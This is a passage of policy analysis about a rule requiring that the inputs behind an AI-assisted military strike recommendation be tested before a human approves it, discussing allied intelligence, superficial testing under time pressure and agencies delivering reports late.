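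Intelligence from allies is a harder problem, because an ally that fears exposing its informant may stop sharing intelligence altogether, including warnings unrelated to strikes. The ally could let one of its own cleared lawyers do the questioning, but the approver would then have to trust someone the ally had chosen. The army could also use the ally's report as a lead, send a drone to watch the warehouse, and seek approval based on what the drone saw, though this takes time and sometimes finds nothing.

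The rule could also produce tests in name only. A system might draw on 300 inputs for one recommendation, and a tester with two hours would have 24 seconds for each. Under pressure to release a strike, she might mark them all as tested without checking them. The approver would then see 300 tested inputs and trust them more than before. The tester would have a manageable number if the rule covered only inputs that change the result when the engineer removes them, alone or together with others from the same source.

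The rule is easiest to defend where the agency could have allowed a test and did not. The approver could ignore that evidence, and give less weight to evidence that arrived too late to test. Agencies might respond by delivering doubtful reports at the last minute, so the system would have to record when each report reached the agency and when it reached the tester.
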